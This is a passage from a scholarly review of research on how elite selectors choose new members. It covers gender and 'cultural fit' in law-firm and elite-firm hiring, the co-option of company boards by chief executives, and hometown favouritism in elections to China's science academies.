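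*Hierarchical Rank and Women's Organizational Mobility*, Gorman and Kmec's study of corporate law firms, found that women's disadvantage grew at higher ranks in internal promotions but not in outside hiring. The increase for promotions fits Kanter's prediction. The result for outside hires is harder to explain, because partners have worked with their own associates for years and should have to guess less about them than about strangers. A senior lawyer who moves between firms may be easier to judge because she brings clients and a public record. Or unequal treatment inside a firm may build up over time and so show most clearly in the firm's own promotions.

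Partners also have to weigh their preferences against their dependence on clients. In *Interorganizational Determinants of Promotion*, Beckman and Phillips found that elite firms promoted more women when their corporate clients had women as chief executives, general counsel or board directors. The effect was stronger in firms with few clients, which had more to lose by displeasing one of them. They also found some support for homophily as an explanation. A body that depends on nobody outside would not face this kind of outside pressure.

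### Preference and the supply of candidates

The main objection to all this evidence is that it cannot cleanly separate selectors' preferences from the supply of candidates. Kanter's observations make her mechanism plausible, but she studied one firm at one time, so she could not compare uncertain and routine work under otherwise similar conditions.

Comparing more firms does not remove the difficulty, because women may avoid joining firms with unpredictable work, or leave them before the partnership decision. Either would produce some of Gorman's result even if the partners were impartial. Gorman acknowledged that female associates left law firms at a higher rate than male associates.

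Current headcounts can also overstate bias. In November 2005, women were about 44% of associates in American law firms but 17% of partners. Many of those partners had joined the profession when far fewer women were lawyers, so the gap overstates any bias in that year's promotions. The relevant comparison is between women's share of the associates considered for partnership in a given year and their share of those promoted.

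Even that pool may be too narrow, because the partners helped shape it. Gorman describes partners who repeatedly give the best assignments to men. By the time of the partnership vote, the men have more skill and better contacts, and the partners can truthfully say they are promoting the better-qualified candidates. At Indsco too, most women worked in jobs with little prospect of advancement, so the firm had helped keep them out of the pool of potential managers.

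Records that follow the same people over time can help with this. *Unpacking the Drivers of Gender Disparities in Promotion to Law Firm Partnership*, a paper for a 2026 conference, uses such records from a major American law firm, with several measures of each lawyer's performance. Such data let researchers compare men and women whose recorded work was equally good, though they still have to ask whether both had the same chance to do good work. Random assignment of selectors, used for some European promotion panels, addresses a different part of the problem because it changes who judges without changing who applies.

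### Adding outsiders to the selectors

Kanter blamed many of the difficulties of Indsco's women managers on their small numbers. She called them tokens, meaning members of a group so outnumbered (by about 85 to 15) that the majority treats them as representatives of their kind. Everyone noticed a token's mistakes, but she had trouble getting her achievements noticed, and her colleagues might test her loyalty. This would tend to make her seem a riskier promotion than a man with the same record. If small numbers are the cause, admitting more women should make later selection fairer.

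Zimmer argues that status matters more than numbers. She cites a 1983 study of schoolteachers by Anthony Dworkin and colleagues, in which being outnumbered by higher-status colleagues harmed women and minority teachers, but being outnumbered by lower-status colleagues did not harm high-status teachers. If all selectors, including women, regard men as better leaders, adding women to the selectors may change little. Kanter's evidence partly supports this, since the women at Indsco generally preferred male bosses. Kanter thought they were backing the people most likely to have power.

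Gorman's earlier study of hiring in law firms suggests that both numbers and status matter. She compared legal directories from 1994 and 1995 to identify each firm's new lawyers, and inferred their sex from their first names. She had coded the hiring criteria of 887 firms, although HRM Guide's *Gender Sterotypes* (2005) puts the number in the study at 700. Firms with a woman in charge of hiring hired a higher proportion of women. The difference shrank as women's share of the partners rose, though almost no firm had more than 28% women partners. Women may have been more likely to apply where a woman did the hiring, so the selectors' choices may not explain all of the difference.

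Firms that listed more stereotypically masculine criteria, such as taking initiative, hired a higher proportion of men, while those with more feminine criteria, such as cooperativeness, hired more women. So a firm could put women in charge of hiring and still favour men if it kept asking for qualities people associate with men.

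## Hiring in elite law firms, banks and consultancies

Gorman inferred partners' preferences from whom they hired and promoted, whereas the sociologist Lauren Rivera asked selectors directly. *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera 2012) describes how leading American law firms, investment banks and management consultancies chose new graduates. Many selectors told Rivera they wanted recruits they would enjoy spending time with. She concluded that employers wanted people who were competent but also culturally similar to themselves, and that they often gave similarity more weight than productivity.

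These junior jobs put new graduates in the top tenth of American household incomes, and Rivera notes that senior posts in government, nonprofits and other companies increasingly require experience at one of these firms. Hiring preferences at this stage can therefore narrow the pool from which boards and committees choose decades later.

### How Rivera studied the firms

Between 2006 and 2008 Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry. They included partners, managing directors, human resources managers and the mid-level staff who interview candidates. She asked what they looked for and how they had judged recent candidates.

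Rivera also asked the evaluators who screened résumés to discuss a set she had invented. The fictional candidates had all attended selective universities and met the firms' minimum grades, but they differed in sex, ethnicity, grades, university prestige, past employer and leisure activities. Rivera used the résumés to prompt discussion, not as an experiment. Several of these traits varied at once, so an evaluator's choice could not be traced to any one of them.

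She also spent nine months in 2006 and 2007 as an unpaid recruiting intern at one firm, which she calls Holt. The firm and her university's ethics rules kept her out of the job interviews, but she talked to evaluators afterward and sat in on the meetings held to decide whom to hire.

Rivera set out to study gender and turned to similarity only after evaluators kept bringing it up. She acknowledges that her own Ivy League education may have encouraged them to dwell on high-status pastimes. She also relied largely on their own accounts of their motives, which people can be wrong about. Unlike most selectors, these evaluators had little reason to hide that they favoured people like themselves, because their firms told them to judge fit.

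### Fit as an official requirement

The firms took most applications through the career offices of universities they had picked for prestige, and students elsewhere had little chance. Screeners selected applicants for interview using grades and extracurricular activities. These applicants had a first interview of 20 to 45 minutes with one or two employees, and those who did well had three to six more in a final round. The interviewers were working lawyers, bankers and consultants who had minimal training in interviewing and might later share an office with the person they chose.

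Rivera counted how many of 120 evaluators used similarity in each of three ways at least once when discussing real or invented candidates. Of these, 117 treated it as something the firm required, 107 responded to it with excitement or a feeling of connection, and 94 found that it helped them understand or value a candidate's qualifications. These counts show how widespread each habit was, but not how often it settled a decision.

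Some evaluators disliked judging candidates on fit. A consultant named Priya (all names are pseudonyms) thought fit should not count at all, but she assessed it because the firm wanted her to. A firm can therefore select for similarity even through interviewers who don't personally want to.

Most interviewers wanted colleagues whose company they would enjoy. They often worked more than 65 hours a week, and colleagues became their main social circle. Many thought the work was "not rocket science" and that training would supply any knowledge a recruit lacked. Most recruits left within four years, and managers also hoped that people who enjoyed one another's company would stay longer.

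About four-fifths of evaluators used some version of what they called the airplane or airport test, in which interviewers imagine being stranded with the candidate on a delayed trip. Human resources staff often endorsed it. One banking director said this test mattered most to him once a candidate had the basic skills.

Evaluators also thought of firms as having personalities, such as "sporty", "egghead", "scrappy" or "white-shoe", an American term for old upper-class firms. One of the invented candidates, Blake, listed lacrosse, squash and rowing among his interests. The hiring manager at a scrappy law firm laughed at the list and rejected him, although his grades met the firm's minimum and he had relevant work experience, which few law students have. A manager at a white-shoe investment bank chose him, partly because he would get on with Sarah, another invented candidate who played squash.

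Blake's sports suggest a wealthy upbringing, so if selectors cared only about high status, both firms should have wanted him. Their disagreement makes more sense if each wanted people like its own staff. Two managers in different industries can only illustrate this, but Rivera saw something similar at Holt. A candidate there had done well on a business problem, but a manager argued against giving him a second interview because his taste for eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film made him "too intellectual". Holt did not invite him back.

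### Judging merit by one's own career

When screening résumés, evaluators mostly compared candidates with the firm's typical employee. In interviews, they more often used themselves as the measure, reasoning that anyone who suited them would suit their colleagues.

Having attended the same university as a candidate sometimes gave evaluators better information. A banker who had been to Yale knew that its course in ethics, politics and economics was among the most demanding there, while someone from elsewhere might have thought it was easy. Cornell and Welch modelled this informational advantage. It can also count against a candidate, because a fellow graduate knows which courses are easy.

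Similarity tended to raise evaluators' opinions of candidates beyond any information it gave about them. Evaluators valued grades if their own had been high and discounted them if their own had been poor. One consultant, a former college athlete, ranked the two athletes among the invented candidates first and second, and declined to interview non-athletes with higher grades, more prestigious schools and relevant work experience. Evaluators favored similar candidates deliberately, because they had done well themselves and expected people with similar histories to do well too.

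Evaluators' excitement about a candidate mattered most in the meetings after the interviews. With so many candidates under discussion, nobody got an offer without a champion, and evaluators argued hardest for people they had felt a connection with. One banker thought her best recent candidate was someone who, like her, had run the New York marathon.

Another banker admitted that he sometimes skipped the numerical questions when he was getting on well with a candidate, because he didn't want to see the person flounder. Selectors who like a candidate may therefore avoid collecting hard evidence, which makes it harder to use such evidence to tell whether selectors favour people like themselves because they lack information or because they prefer similar company.

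Interviewers' preference for people like themselves sometimes helped unusual candidates. Vishal, a soft-spoken banker who felt unlike his colleagues, fought for a shy man when many of the others wanted someone preppy from a private school, and the man got the job. It was the only time Vishal had felt strongly enough to fight for a candidate. A lawyer who had come top of her class at a less prestigious law school took applicants from such schools seriously when most of her colleagues did not. A firm with more varied interviewers would therefore probably hire more varied recruits, even if every interviewer still favoured similar people.

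### What the interview format changed

Rivera asked 120 evaluators to rank their criteria for judging interviewees. Seventy-two ranked fit first, but the share varied a good deal by industry.

| Industry | Interview format | Evaluators who ranked fit first |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Informal conversation | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Investment banks | Conversation with some basic finance questions | 26 of 40 (65%) |
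| Consultancies | Brief conversation, then a business problem lasting 20 to 30 minutes | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Law firms put the most weight on fit, although new lawyers did the least work in teams and with clients. Consultants did the most, so they should have cared most about fit if firms valued it because the job was sociable. Rivera attributes the difference to technical questions, which gave interviewers something else to judge candidates on. The gap between law and consulting is probably too wide to be due to chance in whom she interviewed, but the smaller gap between law and banking could be.

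The industries differ in other ways, and firms that care less about fit may be more willing to adopt technical interviews. Showing that the interview format itself made the difference would require an experiment within one firm, in which some candidates were given a business problem and others only had a conversation.

The pattern is consistent with Kanter's view that selectors rely on similarity when they cannot measure ability. But some preference for similar people seems to remain even when interviewers have better evidence. One consulting manager wrote that a man would "quickly become everyone's best friend" and passed him on to the next round despite his mediocre performance on the business problem.

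A desire for control explains very little of why selectors at these firms chose people like themselves, because new recruits had almost no say over later appointments and most soon left. Selectors can evidently favour similar candidates even when they have no majority to protect.

### Diverse applicants, similar recruits

Human resources managers in these firms wanted more women and ethnic minorities, and the firms spent heavily on attracting them. The managers also regarded cultural sameness as a success. One at a law firm boasted that a summer recruit had told her the new group all had the same personalities. In Rivera's analysis, firms sought surface-level diversity among applicants but deep-level similarity among the people they hired.

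Rivera gives some good reasons to doubt that talk of culture was a cover for preferring men or white people. In most interviews the interviewer and candidate were both white or both men, and evaluators still sorted candidates by culture. At Holt, women and minority applicants received offers at higher rates than men and white applicants. Women applying there were more likely than men to be competitive athletes or former investment bankers, and minorities were more likely than whites to have Ivy League first degrees, so a preference for those backgrounds did not shut them out.

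Holt's figures show that anyone who checked its fairness by counting recruits' sex and race would have missed the similarity it was selecting for. The figures don't prove that Holt was impartial, because the women and minorities who applied may have been stronger candidates.

It is also possible that elite students were all so able that hobbies only broke ties. Rivera answers that they still varied in class rank, coursework, work experience and test scores, and that firms could have used these more. This is only partly convincing, since small differences among students who all meet a high standard may be a poor guide to who will do the job well. But interviewers do more than break ties when they advance a man with a mediocre case performance or skip the hard questions.

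Rivera's book *Pedigree: How Elite Students Get Elite Jobs* (2015) extends the argument to social class. According to NYU Law's account of a talk on the book, she argues that the criteria firms use favour the affluent, and that more standardised interviews would be fairer. The bias begins with the list of universities and continues with the activities on the résumé. Evaluators preferred pursuits that take years of practice and a good deal of parents' money, and questioned candidates to check that their involvement was genuine. Less affluent students more often believe that classroom achievement matters most, and spend their time accordingly.

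A student who takes up competitive rowing in the final year cannot pass for someone who has always rowed. But women and minorities with the right background could meet the standard, so it was individualist in Parkin's sense with respect to sex and race.

### Testing class with invented applicants

Interviews can reveal how selectors think, but not whether an otherwise identical applicant from a poorer family would have done worse. Rivera and Tilcsik (2016), in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, tested this by sending one application from a fictitious law student to each of 316 offices of large American law firms. The applications were for summer posts, the usual way into such firms. The students had the same academic and work records and differed only in sex and signs of class.

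According to the NZ Herald, the privileged applicants had the surname Cabot and listed sailing, polo and classical music. The others had the surname Clark and signs of modest means, such as a financial aid award. All of them attended second-tier law schools, so that a famous school would not influence the result.

| Applicant | Invited to interview |
|---|---|
| Higher-class man | 16% |
| Higher-class woman | 4% |
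| Lower-class woman | 6% |
| Lower-class man | 1% |

The higher-class man received more invitations than the other three applicants combined. Only 22 offices invited anyone, so the differences among the other three may be due to chance and are not enough to conclude that lower-class women do better than lower-class men. The higher-class man's advantage is much less likely to be due to chance.

A survey experiment and interviews with lawyers suggested why signs of a higher-class background on a résumé, such as sailing and polo, helped men but not women. Lawyers thought higher-class applicants of both sexes would suit a large firm's culture and clients, but they suspected higher-class women of being less committed to a demanding career, which cancelled the benefit.

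The experiment shows that signs of class can change an applicant's chances when qualifications are equal, which Rivera's interviews could not establish. It is weaker evidence that selectors wanted people like themselves, because a partner who grew up poor might also choose the polo player, expecting rich clients to like him. The experiment also ends at the invitation to interview, before the conversations in which Rivera's evaluators looked for a personal connection.

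### Later evidence from America, Britain and India

In *The Labor Market Value of Taste*, Thomas (2018) looked for the same bias in middle-income jobs. She answered advertisements for sales, customer service, administrative and clerical work in four American cities, sending each employer one résumé with highbrow tastes in music, sport and food and another with lowbrow tastes. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, she sent 2,096 résumés for 1,048 openings.

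Taste made a clear difference only for women applying for customer-facing jobs. Employers responded positively to 16.4% of those with highbrow tastes and 13.3% of those with lowbrow tastes. This effect was smaller than the one among law firm applicants, where men benefited instead of women. The statistical evidence for it was also modest, and was strongest for formal interview requests.

Thomas then asked 1,428 hiring managers to rate similar résumés for a hotel job. They rated applicants with highbrow tastes as more polished and slightly more competent, but slightly less warm. They still leaned towards these applicants, mainly because of their polish. This is nearly the reverse of the airport test, in which Rivera's evaluators chose people whose company they expected to enjoy. The survey also found no clear difference between male and female applicants, so the special effect on women needs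 another test.

The British evidence is also mixed. Thomas describes a 2009 experiment in which Michelle Jackson sent applications for professional and managerial jobs. Applicants with certain combinations of upper-class traits got more replies, but the replies were not consistently more positive. This suggests that employers notice class, but the result is much weaker than the one for American law firms.

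Shukla's *Making the Elite* (2024) comes closer to testing fit interviews themselves. It uses recruitment records for more than 1,000 jobs at multinational companies that hired from one elite Indian college. Each employer put candidates through four rounds, ending with an informal, non-technical interview that often assessed fit. Nearly 90% of the hiring gap between advantaged and disadvantaged castes arose in that last round.

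An earlier version, *Making the Elite* (Shukla 2022), adds that the gap did not arise in written aptitude tests or in large group debates designed to assess social skills. It is therefore hard to argue that the final interviewers noticed weaker social skills that the earlier rounds had missed. Interviewers asked about family background and neighbourhood, which can reveal caste.

Shukla also reports that recruits from disadvantaged castes won promotion at higher rates than their colleagues, including in the most selective jobs. We would expect this if interviewers had held them to a higher standard, but the evidence is not conclusive, because it compares only averages and managers decide who is promoted. The gap also does not show that interviewers favoured their own caste, because a general preference for high-caste recruits would produce the same gap whatever the interviewer's caste.

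### The case for choosing people who fit

The research in favour of fit concerns shared values at work. In 1991 Jennifer Chatman published a study of 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms, comparing what each recruit valued in a workplace with what the firm valued. Recruits whose values matched the firm's on arrival adjusted faster, and those with the closest match were more satisfied and stayed longer. Since replacing trained staff is expensive, a firm could reasonably prefer such a recruit to a slightly more skilled one.

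Later research links employees' fit with their organisation more strongly to job satisfaction than to performance. Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2005 and found that fit had a correlation of about 0.44 with job satisfaction and 0.07 with overall job performance. Part of the correlation with satisfaction may arise because people who enjoy a job are likely to feel that they fit.

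Rivera accepts that fit can help. In a newspaper article, *Guess Who Doesn't Fit In at Work* (Rivera 2015), she cites Southwest Airlines, which screened applicants for willingness to entertain passengers because a fun atmosphere was part of its business. She objects that the firms she studied judged fit by what people did for fun, whereas Chatman had measured what they valued at work. Interviewers saw a shared interest in scuba diving or single-malt whisky as a sign of fit, but not a shared love of teamwork. At one hiring meeting, a partner who supported the Boston Red Sox opposed a candidate for supporting their baseball rivals, the New York Yankees.

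Interviewers who had been athletes valued sport, while non-athletes were quick to praise other pursuits. If hobbies were a reliable guide to work, interviewers should have agreed on which ones mattered. Their disagreement weakens a possible defence of the firms, that hobbies are evidence of working habits because a rower, for example, has probably learned to train hard and rely on a team. Evaluators also already judged the manner needed with clients under a separate heading, "polish".

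Rivera did not measure the firms' performance, so none of this shows that hiring for shared leisure harmed them. She thought similarity might help colleagues trust one another but make them less careful in their decisions. Shared hobbies might also have reduced turnover, as managers hoped. To find out, a firm would have to check whether recruits whose interests closely matched their interviewers' stayed longer and worked better than other recruits.

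Another reason not to insist on a match at the start is that an employer can create some of the likeness after hiring. In Chatman's study, recruits who went through the most intensive socialisation at work came to fit their firms better. Rivera makes a similar point about colleagues growing more alike as they work together.

*Stop Hiring for "Cultural Fit"* (Kellogg Insight 2020) recommends testing skills before anyone meets the candidate, defining the culture by what the organisation is trying to do, and limiting how far an interviewer's sense of fit can affect the decision. Consultants gave less weight to fit, which offers some support for testing skills, but no trial has established how well the three measures work together.

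### Junior recruits and future equals

The evaluators Rivera studied were hiring people for positions junior to their own. She points out that similarity might matter either more or less when evaluators are choosing an equal or a superior.

Members who choose a colleague for life have more reason to want pleasant company than a banker whose recruit will probably leave within four years. The colleague will also vote, so members have a further motive to choose someone who will help them keep control. But members of a senior body can examine decades of a candidate's work, whereas firms hiring new graduates have grades and hobbies to go on. Members have often known the candidate for years, so they have less need to guess at character from personal interests. This familiarity also carries a risk, because the people members know best are likely to be those who already resemble them.

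## Company directors choosing new directors

Company directors choose equals who will vote alongside them, mostly people they or their contacts have worked with. A board must oversee the chief executive on behalf of shareholders, which includes setting the executive's pay and dismissing a poor performer, but the chief executive often influences who joins the board. New directors may be less willing to challenge a chief executive whom they resemble or to whom they owe their seats. Researchers have looked for signs of this in pay, dismissals and share prices, mostly at large American companies.

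### How a company fills a board seat

Shareholders legally elect the directors, but the board usually proposes one candidate for each seat and the shareholders approve the list. *Director Appointments*, by Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, cites a count of 13,384 director elections, of which only four were contested. Nominees typically receive more than 90% of the votes. In 2009, 93 directors at 50 companies received less than half of the votes cast, but none had to leave.

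After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, the main American stock exchanges required a majority of each listed company's directors to be independent, which broadly means that they neither work for the company nor have business or family ties to it. Only independent directors may now sit on the committee that nominates new directors. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) reports that about 54% of the companies in its sample had either no nominating committee or one that included the chief executive in 1998, compared with about 2% in 2010. But chief executives still have some influence, since they at least approve the list of nominees.

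### Where boards find candidates

Companies don't advertise board vacancies, and candidates don't apply. Cai and colleagues examined 9,923 appointments made between 2003 and 2014. They counted new directors as having a professional tie to the board if they had previously worked at the same company as a sitting director, or had worked with someone who had. By this definition, 69% of new directors had a tie to the board, compared with 13% of all directors in the database. The odds of having a tie were therefore about 15 times as high among new directors as among all directors in the database.

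Most people in the database were never realistic candidates for a given seat, so Cai and colleagues also used a narrower comparison pool of directors whom similar companies in the same metropolitan area had appointed at about the same time. These directors were therefore evidently qualified and willing to serve. Within this pool, a tie to the board raised a candidate's odds of appointment by 64%, a substantial advantage but far smaller than in the first comparison. The narrower pool may understate the advantage, since it leaves out capable people who never joined any board because no director knew them.

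Ties through education (7% of new directors) and social clubs (2%) were much rarer, and most of the directors who had them also had a professional tie. The database probably misses many club memberships, but directors still seem to rely much more on shared work than on the shared leisure that mattered to Rivera's interviewers.

Knowing a candidate also made boards more willing to appoint someone different from their existing members. A previous working relationship raised by 32% the odds that an all-male board would appoint a woman, and by 30% the odds that a board would appoint someone with a skill it lacked. This fits the information explanation, since directors may rely less on outward similarity when they have seen a candidate's work.

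Since 2003, American companies have had to disclose what kind of person or firm recommended each new independent director. In *Searching For Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023) found these disclosures for only 26% of 20,746 directors appointed from 2010 onwards. The table shows the main sources disclosed.

| Who recommended the director | Share of disclosed appointments | Share of these directors who were women |
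|---|---|---|
| Search firm | 44% | 38% |
| Independent director | 30% | 30% |
| Chief executive or other executive | 20% | 23% |

About a quarter of the directors whom search firms recommended already had a direct tie to the board, and in 70% of those cases the tie was to the chief executive. Ferri and colleagues suspect that the search firm's main role in such cases was to certify someone the board already knew. They also think that the disclosures overstate the use of search firms, which small companies use less, and understate recommendations by chief executives, which companies have a reason to hide.

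### Whether new directors resemble the executive or the board

Westphal and Zajac's *Who Shall Govern?* (1995) studied 413 large American companies from 1986 to 1991. New directors tended to resemble either the chief executive or the existing directors, whichever had more power. Executive pay also tended to be more generous where the chief executive and the board were more alike.

According to *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Fracassi and Tate, 2012), the 1995 study measured similarity by age, professional background, education level and whether people were company insiders or outsiders. These traits do not include sex or race, so the result mainly concerns similarity in careers.

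Power is harder to measure because outsiders rarely see how a board reaches its decisions. Researchers usually infer it from formal arrangements. For example, they treat a chief executive who also chairs the board as more powerful than one who answers to a separate chair. Fracassi and Tate also used the executive's length of service and the company's defences against shareholders and takeovers. These measures are rough, since a respected chief executive may dominate a board that has strong formal powers.

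New directors resembled whichever side had more power, which is evidence that selectors' preferences matter. If boards were uniform only because qualified candidates were uniform, this pattern should not have appeared. However, companies with powerful chief executives might draw on different pools of candidates. For instance, a company run by its founder may attract people like the founder.

The pattern does not show whether the stronger side wanted pleasant company or allies. Zajac and Westphal (1996), in *Director Reputation, CEO-Board Power, and the Dynamics of Board Interlocks*, addressed this by following 491 large companies for seven years and looking at what directors had done on other boards. They argue that powerful chief executives favoured directors from boards that had given up control over management, while powerful boards favoured directors from boards that had increased their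 control. A desire for control would explain these choices, whereas a taste for similar company would not. However, directors might also favour active overseers because they believe in oversight.

Boards also choose chief executives. Zajac and Westphal (1996), in *Who Shall Succeed?*, found that more powerful boards were more likely to replace a chief executive with someone more like themselves. Similarity between a chief executive and a board therefore does not show which of them chose the other.

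### Directors who joined under the chief executive

In research on company boards, a "co-opted" director is one who joined after the current chief executive took office. This differs from co-optation, because a board can have filled all its own vacancies and still have no co-opted directors when a new chief executive arrives. Coles and colleagues measure co-option as the share of a board's directors who are co-opted, so it is 0.6 if six of ten joined under the current chief executive. Co-option averaged 0.47 between 1996 and 2010 among companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, even though 69% of directors were formally independent.

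When co-option was one standard deviation (0.32) higher, chief executives were paid about 7% (roughly $345,000 a year) more. Their wealth was not tied more closely to the share price, so the extra pay does not seem to compensate them for taking more risk. Capital spending was also about 3% higher, but Coles and colleagues could not tell whether this harmed shareholders.

The same increase in co-option was associated with an almost two-thirds weaker link between poor share returns and dismissal. Because companies often describe dismissals as voluntary, Coles and colleagues counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, including any who left for a better job. In the same estimates, chief executives whose boards were more co-opted were more likely to leave before 60, so their jobs were not safer overall. One possible reason is that co-option builds up over an executive's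 time in office and tends to be high near the end, although the estimates allow for length of service.

Formal independence made little difference. Independent directors who had joined under the chief executive were associated with higher pay for the chief executive and a weaker link between results and dismissal. Those who were already on the board when the chief executive arrived were associated with the opposite. The share of independent directors stays at around 69% over a chief executive's time in office, but a growing proportion of them joined after the chief executive did.

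### Friends of the chief executive

Co-option counts directors who joined under the chief executive, whether or not they are friends with him or similar to him. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) examined social ties instead. In its data, 87% of boards met the usual definition of independence, but only 62% were also socially independent of the chief executive. Companies with socially independent boards paid their chief executives less and tied both pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

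Fracassi and Tate looked for ties between chief executives and outside directors through education, other employment, clubs and charities at 2,083 companies between 2000 and 2007. About one in six outside directors had such a tie, and companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to add directors with ties. Companies where these ties were common also made worse acquisitions. Their bids cost shareholders an average of $473 million, $354 million more than other companies' bids. The harm was concentrated in companies whose shareholders had weak rights. The exchanges' new rules increased the number of independent directors but did not significantly change the proportion with ties to the chief executive.

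Chief executives might choose people who defer to any boss, or directors might become loyal to the particular executive who helped appoint them. The evidence that powerful executives favoured people from passive boards suggests that they chose directors for deference. Ferri and colleagues found signs of loyalty to a particular executive. After joining a board, directors recommended by executives faced more opposition in shareholder votes than those recommended by independent directors, which suggests that shareholders thought the executives' picks sided with management. The executives' picks had not faced more opposition on other boards in the past. The two studies cover different decades and measure deference differently, so both explanations may be right.

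### Could generous pay come first?

Westphal and Zajac followed companies over several years, so they could examine pay after directors had become more similar to the chief executive. Even so, similarity may not have caused the higher pay. A chief executive with excellent results can demand both more money and congenial directors, and a board already inclined to be generous may let the chief executive choose new members. Westphal and Zajac also found that powerful chief executives get directors similar to themselves, which makes the problem worse because power could raise pay directly.

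Coles and colleagues addressed some of these possibilities by comparing each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies, such as a tradition of paying well. They also accounted for how long the chief executive had served and, separately, for how experienced the directors were. The association between co-option and pay remained.

The exchanges' rule requiring a majority of independent directors provided a better test. Companies that did not comply in 2001 generally added independent directors, who joined under the sitting chief executive. Co-option therefore rose because of the rule, not because the chief executive had become more powerful or better paid. Coles and colleagues still found that co-option raised the chief executive's pay. Its effect on the link between performance and dismissal had weaker statistical support, and its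 effect on investment was too uncertain to establish.

This test supports the direction of the effect on pay more than its size. The estimate was almost four times as large as the ordinary one. It implies that a chief executive's pay would more than double if the board went from having no co-opted directors to having only co-opted directors, which is hard to believe. The method assumes that, apart from changing co-option, the reforms affected pay equally at companies that already complied and those that did not. This may be wrong, because companies with few independent directors probably had more to change.

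Fracassi and Tate used directors' deaths and retirements in a similar way, since these are less likely to result from recent events at the company. A company's value rose after it lost a director with a tie to the chief executive, and the change was significantly more positive than after the loss of a director without one. The deaths are more convincing evidence than the retirements, because directors can choose when to retire.

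Reverse causation is therefore unlikely to fully explain the results. But these tests concern when directors joined and whom they knew, not whether they resembled the chief executive, and the evidence that similarity itself raises pay is weaker.

Less pressure on an executive may also have benefits. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, mainly where the co-opted directors are independent, and suggests that these boards protect managers from dismissal when a risky project fails. Coles and colleagues found preliminary evidence that co-option was associated with higher company value where the executive's specialised knowledge was especially important. Such companies might benefit from being slower to dismiss an executive after a bad year.

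### When knowing one another helps

Directors' ties to one another seem to have different effects from their ties to the chief executive. The University of South Carolina's research summary *Board Social Capital and CEO Pay* reports that CEO pay was more in line with shareholder returns where independent directors had longer and stronger ties to others on the board. *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* also found that connections among directors improved oversight. One reason may be that a director who trusts her colleagues can raise doubts about the chief executive with them before confronting him.

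Investors also appear to distinguish between ties to the board and ties to the chief executive. Cai and colleagues found that share prices rose when complex companies, or those facing strong competition, appointed someone with a professional tie to the board. Directors at these companies may have more to gain from working together easily. When the new director had a tie to the chief executive, the share price fell and the director later received fewer votes.

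The value of knowing a candidate personally also depends on what a board could learn without it. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* describes research on chief executives who had previously worked with a director of the company that hired them. Shareholders did not benefit from these connections in the United States, Britain, Australia or Canada, where companies must disclose a lot about executives' backgrounds, but they did benefit in continental Europe, where disclosure is more limited. This supports the idea that people choose candidates they know partly because they have better information about those candidates.

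### Directors who look different

Chief executives who prefer directors like themselves have come under pressure to appoint people with different backgrounds. Appointments at Fortune 500 companies suggest that these chief executives have responded by choosing people from different backgrounds who had already worked with other chief executives like them. This tendency was stronger when the new director differed more from the chief executive.

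For example, a chief executive who trained in finance might appoint a younger woman who trained as an engineer, after learning that she had supported two chief executives much like him. The board would become more diverse on the surface, but he would have some assurance about how she would behave. At the Fortune 500 companies, new directors who differed from the chief executive tended to hold down his pay, but less so if they had worked with executives like him.

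Flattery can also help someone without the usual background to reach a board. For *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, Westphal and Stern (2006) surveyed managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies. Managers who flattered their chief executive, agreed with his opinions and did him favours were more likely to join other boards on which he sat. This partly made up for lacking an elite education or belonging to a demographic minority. Managers without those advantages had to ingratiate themselves more to have the same chance of a seat. A board that recruited them might therefore become more diverse but remain just as deferential to the chief executive.

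In *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, Miah and Hasan (2025) argue that co-opted boards adopt takeover defences that block potential outside discipline, and that they help managers obtain higher pay. Miah and Hasan found that gender diversity on the board and in management reduced the harm. However, search firms recommend women more often than chief executives do, so chief executives may have had less influence over recruitment to boards with many women, which could explain some of the better oversight.

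## Shared hometowns in China's science academies and Politburo

In most research on hiring and company boards, candidates benefited from knowing or resembling the selectors. Two studies of China, which share three authors, found that a hometown tie can help in one elite body and hurt in another. Sharing a hometown with a member of the selection committee raised a candidate's chance of election to the country's science academies by 39%. Sharing a hometown with a sitting member of the Politburo, the group of about 25 people who lead the Communist Party, roughly halved a candidate's chance of joining it.

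Hometown ties have long been a basis for exchanging favours in China, where migrants to cities often form associations with people from the same place. The Communist Party banned these associations in 2015 because it thought they encouraged corruption among officials. Birthplace is also useful to researchers because candidates cannot change it to please selectors.

### How the academies chose fellows

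The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering elect new fellows every two years. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2017) covers 4,921 candidacies between 2001 and 2013. Either a fellow or an employer could nominate a candidate, though an employer needed the approval of the ministry or other authority above it.

Each academy has departments for fields such as chemistry, and a standing committee of 15 to 23 fellows runs each department. In the first stage of an election, the committee sent applications to groups of specialists, who wrote assessments. All the department's fellows then voted by mail on every candidate, and about 40% advanced to the next stage.

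In the second stage, the committee picked three fellows, who assessed the remaining candidates and reported to the department. The department's fellows then met in person, voted on a shortlist slightly longer than the number of seats, and voted again. The candidates with the most votes won, provided they reached a minimum share. Committee members had to attend this meeting, but other fellows could stay away.

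### Isolating the effect of a hometown

Fisman and colleagues counted candidates as connected if they came from the same city as someone on their department's standing committee. About 10% of candidates were connected. Of these, 19.6% won election, compared with 13.7% of the others.

A city with excellent schools might produce both committee members and strong candidates, which would create a gap without favouritism. Fisman and colleagues therefore compared candidates in the same department and year, and adjusted for age, rank and research record. Candidates with a hometown tie were then 5.3 percentage points more likely to succeed, a difference equal to 39% of the unconnected candidates' success rate. The estimate was still 4.8 points when they also adjusted for differences between cities by comparing candidates from the same city with and without a tie.

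Sharing a hometown with an ordinary fellow in the department, or with a committee member in another department, made no difference, as would be expected if committee members were the source of the advantage. When a city gained a committee member, its candidates' success rate rose from 14.7% to 21.3%, and when it lost one, the rate fell from 18.3% to 12.8%. There were only 60 such changes, but they are consistent with the main result.

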